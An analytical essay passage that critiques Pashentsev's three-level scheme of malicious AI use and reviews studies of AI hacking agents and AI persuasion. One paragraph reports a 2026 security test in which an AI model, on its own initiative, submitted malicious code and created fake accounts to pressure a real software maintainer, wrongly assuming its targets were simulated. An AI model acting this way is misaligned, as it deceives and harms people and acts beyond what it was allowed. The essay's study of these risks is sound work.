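Pashentsev ends the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report with forecasts for each level, some for the next three years and some reaching to 2040. He expects threats at all three levels to grow as AI becomes cheaper and the world less stable.

At the first level, Pashentsev thought that hostility to AI might grow into lasting panic and active rejection of the technology. In his Russian International Affairs Council article, he repeated that serious harm from AI could provoke "new Luddite" movements, which malicious actors could exploit. The original Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. He saw the greatest danger in companies using AI to replace workers without creating other jobs or retraining people. He also considered the opposite extreme, in which sects form around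 faith in a coming superintelligence.

One can check part of this forecast with the Pew Research Center surveys Pashentsev used. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. Concern in the United States was still high by then, but it had stopped growing. The rest of the forecast is hard to test because Pashentsev says only that such movements are possible, not how large they would be.

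The second-level forecast was more precise. It drew on an experiment by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who built websites with security flaws and let AI agents attack them without telling the agents what the flaws were. An agent running on GPT-4 succeeded in 73.3% of the tests and one running on GPT-3.5 in 6.7%, while the open models, which anyone can download, failed. Pashentsev predicted that within a year, open models would match GPT-4, and GPT-5 would be released and able to hack any site.

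He was right about open models. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, already scored about as well as the original GPT-4 on standard tests. The PromptLock prototype ran on an open model, so a criminal who copied the idea would not need an account that an AI company might notice and close. His forecast about GPT-5 was wrong. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, about sixteen months after the forecast, it judged that GPT-5 fell short of the company's threshold for "high" hacking ability, which is far below being able to hack any site. Later models have become much better at hacking, so the general direction of his forecast was right.

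At the third level, Pashentsev expected chatbots and avatars to use deepfakes to manipulate people cheaply and in real time, with personalized messages. His main evidence was CounterCloud, a system that one researcher built in two months and ran for less than $400 a month. It automatically produced anti-Russian stories, invented historical events and cast doubt on genuine articles. It reportedly wrote convincing content 90% of the time. Because its creator did not release it on the internet, it showed that such material is cheap to make, but not that it changes anyone's mind.

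Pashentsev seems to have been aware of the gap. In the same text, he lists nine advantages AI can give psychological operations. He says the amount and speed of information were among those already achieved, but that nobody had yet achieved greater credibility and emotional force in practice. Experiments published in 2025 showed that chatbots can shift people's opinions, but results were mixed on whether tailoring the message to the individual helps. The forecast has therefore been more accurate about cost and chatbots than about personalization.

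## Errors to check for when using the scheme

Most of the doubtful placements in the country studies come from a few errors. An analyst may mistake criticism of AI for an attack, guess at a culprit's main aim, assume a culprit where there is none, or treat the third level's top rank as proven. An English-language search found no published review of *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security*. There may be reviews in Russian or critiques of the scheme elsewhere, but the objections below are original analysis.

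### Treating criticism as a first-level threat

Pashentsev and his co-authors had no evidence of deliberate lying when they placed George Soros's speech on China and the Fox News coverage at the first level.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev treated criticism of a Russian law in much the same way. The law, from April 2020, allowed AI experiments in Moscow under a special legal regime, which the website RIA Katyusha compared to a concentration camp. They took the comparison as a sign of possible campaigns against Russian and Chinese AI. Yet in the same passage they accept that companies could misuse personal data, for example to send people aggressive advertising. The comparison was wildly exaggerated, but people often exaggerate about things they sincerely fear, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev partly shared this fear.

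An analyst who judged by tone alone would have to put Pashentsev's own warnings at the first level too. Besides predicting job losses, he says in the Russian International Affairs Council article that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task a human can, could easily become a weapon of mass destruction. In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report, he cites a June 2023 survey of 119 chief executives in which 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

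A motive isn't enough to show dishonesty either. Pashentsev notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world". Altman's assessments of the risk became much more moderate after Microsoft strengthened its position in OpenAI, and Pashentsev thinks the change was hardly an accident. He may be right, but either the warning or the later reassurance could have been dishonest, or Altman could have changed his mind. To place either statement at the first level, an analyst would need evidence that Altman didn't believe it when he made it.

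The best defence against treating negative opinion of AI as a first-level threat is Pashentsev's own wording, which calls it "favorable ground" for such threats. He attributes American distrust of AI to low trust in institutions rather than to liars, and cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which only 8% of Americans expressed confidence in Congress. This explanation works less well for Finland, where only 16% of people trusted AI in a survey of 17 countries, although Finns generally trust their institutions. But the distinction between favorable ground and a threat holds whatever causes the distrust.

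For each first-level case, the user should write down the exact claim, the evidence that it is false, the evidence that the speaker knew it was false, and who gained. If either kind of evidence is missing, the user should label the case "public criticism" or "favourable ground".

### Guessing the main aim

People who misuse AI rarely say whether they mainly intended to affect others psychologically. In March 2017, the Chinese company Tencent offered two chatbots on its messaging service QQ. When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!", the chatbot BabyQ replied by asking whether such a corrupt and incompetent regime could live forever. The other chatbot told users that its Chinese dream was to go to America. Tencent removed both and said that outside companies had provided them.

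Someone may have trained the chatbots to embarrass the party, which would make this a third-level threat. Or the chatbots may have picked up the remarks from ordinary users, in which case there was no attack. Bazarkina and Pashentsev rightly didn't accuse the developers, and said only that such a case could rise to the third level if antisocial actors deliberately trained a chatbot.

Pashentsev is less careful about large technology companies. In the introduction to the 2024 report, he describes a worldwide "game based on inflated expectations" of AI. He asks who holds the most advanced tools of psychological influence and whose financial interests are at stake, and says there is abundant data to answer this. But a company can profit from hype whether it lies, believes its own forecasts, or keeps quiet while others exaggerate. Later in the same text, Pashentsev says that no central plan or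 conspiracy is behind the damage to people's consciousness, and compares the culprits to parasites that feed on a sick society while fighting each other. If he is right, it's even harder to tell what any one of them mainly intended.

Pashentsev points to signs that an analyst can observe, such as the size of a deepfake's audience or an information campaign that accompanies an attack. Police and courts also infer intent from what people do. These signs reduce the guesswork, but the 2020 and 2024 statements of the scheme contain no coding rules for weighing one sign against another and report no test of whether analysts agree.

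Such a test would be cheap. Two analysts would place the same hundred cases without consulting each other, and then compare their answers. Some agreement would be luck, especially if both put most cases at the second level. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the analysts agreed on 70% of the cases and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa would be 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The ten country chapters would provide plenty of cases, and their conflicting treatment of hacked voice assistants suggests the score might be low.

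Until someone runs the test, each placement should include the evidence for the aim, the next most likely level, and the finding that would change the analyst's mind. For the Tencent chatbots, the entry could be "no level assigned; third level if someone trained them to give these answers".

### Assuming a malicious actor

Some cases may have no malicious aim to guess at. In the 2024 report, Pashentsev introduces his third-level examples by saying that AI can already influence public consciousness, but three of the four cases he gives have no obvious malicious actor.

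If Pashentsev is right, knowing that deepfakes exist led people to mistake the genuine video from Gabon for one. He gives no source for his claim that this mistake caused the coup attempt, and no evidence of what the plotters believed. If someone knowingly called the real video a deepfake for political gain, that would be a first-level threat. Without evidence that anyone did this, the case belongs outside the scheme.

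Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign in South Korea used a deepfake avatar for the ordinary purpose of winning votes. The avatar's creators believed it was the world's first official deepfake candidate, and seven million people visited a website to ask it questions. Pashentsev says the avatar helped Yoon win, but the number of visitors doesn't show how many people changed their vote. He worries more about avatars that give politicians qualities they don't have, and he asks whether "deepfake presidents" will soon replace televised ones. Speechwriters and photographers also flatter candidates, so unless an analyst can say what was dishonest about the avatar, a fair entry is "open campaign use, no malicious purpose shown".

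Pashentsev cites a commentator who found Eliot Higgins's pictures of a Trump arrest very obviously fake but thought that nobody could see them without a strong emotional reaction. Images can indeed affect people without fooling them, but that doesn't show why Higgins made these pictures. The maker and the people who spread the pictures need separate entries.

All three cases appear under a heading about malicious use, but a reader who counts them as malicious will overstate the threat. Pashentsev could reply that the cases only illustrate what the technology can do. He never calls Higgins malicious, for example. He also accepts that AI can do harm without malicious intent. In the Russian International Affairs Council article, he says that mistakes in introducing AI can feed public panic, and that some of the knowledge produced by a very capable research AI could destroy society "even without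 the participation of malicious actors".

Pashentsev expects malice to come only from humans until "strong AI" exists, by which he means a system with some equivalent of human consciousness, including desires, intentions and will. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI model acted on its own initiative to submit malicious code and create fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

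If a criminal had ordered the same attack, the fake accounts would make it a borderline threat, because the plan depended on deceiving one person. But no human wanted the attack, so the case fails the first step of the decision procedure. Users should record it outside the scheme, as harmful behaviour by an AI system with no known malicious human behind it. That way, they do not have to invent a culprit or decide whether a model can be malicious.

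### Taking the ranking as proven

Pashentsev ranks the third level highest because reliable psychological control would make the other two auxiliary. A government that could make another country's officials and voters want to surrender would have little need to attack its power stations, and a false story about AI would be only one of the messages in its campaign.

He cites Germany as a historical example and says manipulation of public consciousness ensured Hitler's victory in the 1933 Reichstag election. But before the vote that March, the Nazis already controlled the Prussian police, stormtroopers were beating up opponents, and the government had arrested thousands of Communists. Even then, the party won only about 44% of the vote. The Nazis relied on both propaganda and force, so the example doesn't show that control of minds makes force secondary.

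The ranking also depends on what AI can do for a psychological operation. The nine advantages on Pashentsev's list are:

1. the amount of information an operator can produce;
2. the speed of producing and spreading it;
3. new ways to obtain and process data;
4. predictive analytics;
5. better decisions through AI analysis of large data sets;
6. new ways to educate people with intelligent systems;
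7. the apparent credibility of the information, whether true or false;
8. its intellectual and emotional force;
9. a higher level of thinking, through general or strong AI and the merging of human and machine intelligence.

Pashentsev counted the first six as achieved. He thought improvements to existing technology could provide credibility and emotional force, but that the ninth might need scientific breakthroughs. The count comes from a research project that ran from 2021 to 2023, before the largest experiments on AI persuasion.

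In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the models moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the view they were arguing for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

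Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more, but telling it to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. An analyst who looks only for falsehoods could therefore miss an effective third-level campaign.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in four experiments involving 6,923 participants, who weren't told which they were talking to. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In one test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

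Participants in the donation test also rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Across the opinion experiments, people mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. So AI now has credibility and emotional force, at least in text conversations, and Pashentsev's count of six is out of date. Both advantages also seem to depend on how much information AI gives and how quickly. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

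These effects do not amount to reliable control. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to humans was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

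Another error is to assume that AI that changes people's opinions will also make them act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to consider signing real petitions, which required their name and email address. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A hostile campaign could use AI to get a country's existing protesters onto the streets, but that would not show that it could control the people who disagree with them.

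There is much less evidence about real campaigns. Participants in all these experiments were paid to take part, whereas a real operator has to find an audience and keep its attention. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Those reports are evidence that operators use the technology, but not that it works. The researchers also point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness. A dull message with a huge audience may therefore have more effect than a very persuasive chatbot that few people talk to.

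Pashentsev doesn't claim that anyone has achieved such control yet. He also warns of sudden destabilization, which doesn't require a lasting effect, since a lie on the eve of an election needs to work for only a day. Repeated conversations might also have a stronger or longer effect than a single one, but researchers have yet to test this. The ranking is a reasonable guess about future technology, but it should not decide priorities today.

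For a third-level case, the record should include how many people the campaign reached, whether they changed their opinions or behaviour, and for how long. Anything that nobody has measured should be recorded as "unknown". If money for defence is short, the third-level label alone is not a reason to deal with a fake video before a cyberattack on a hospital.
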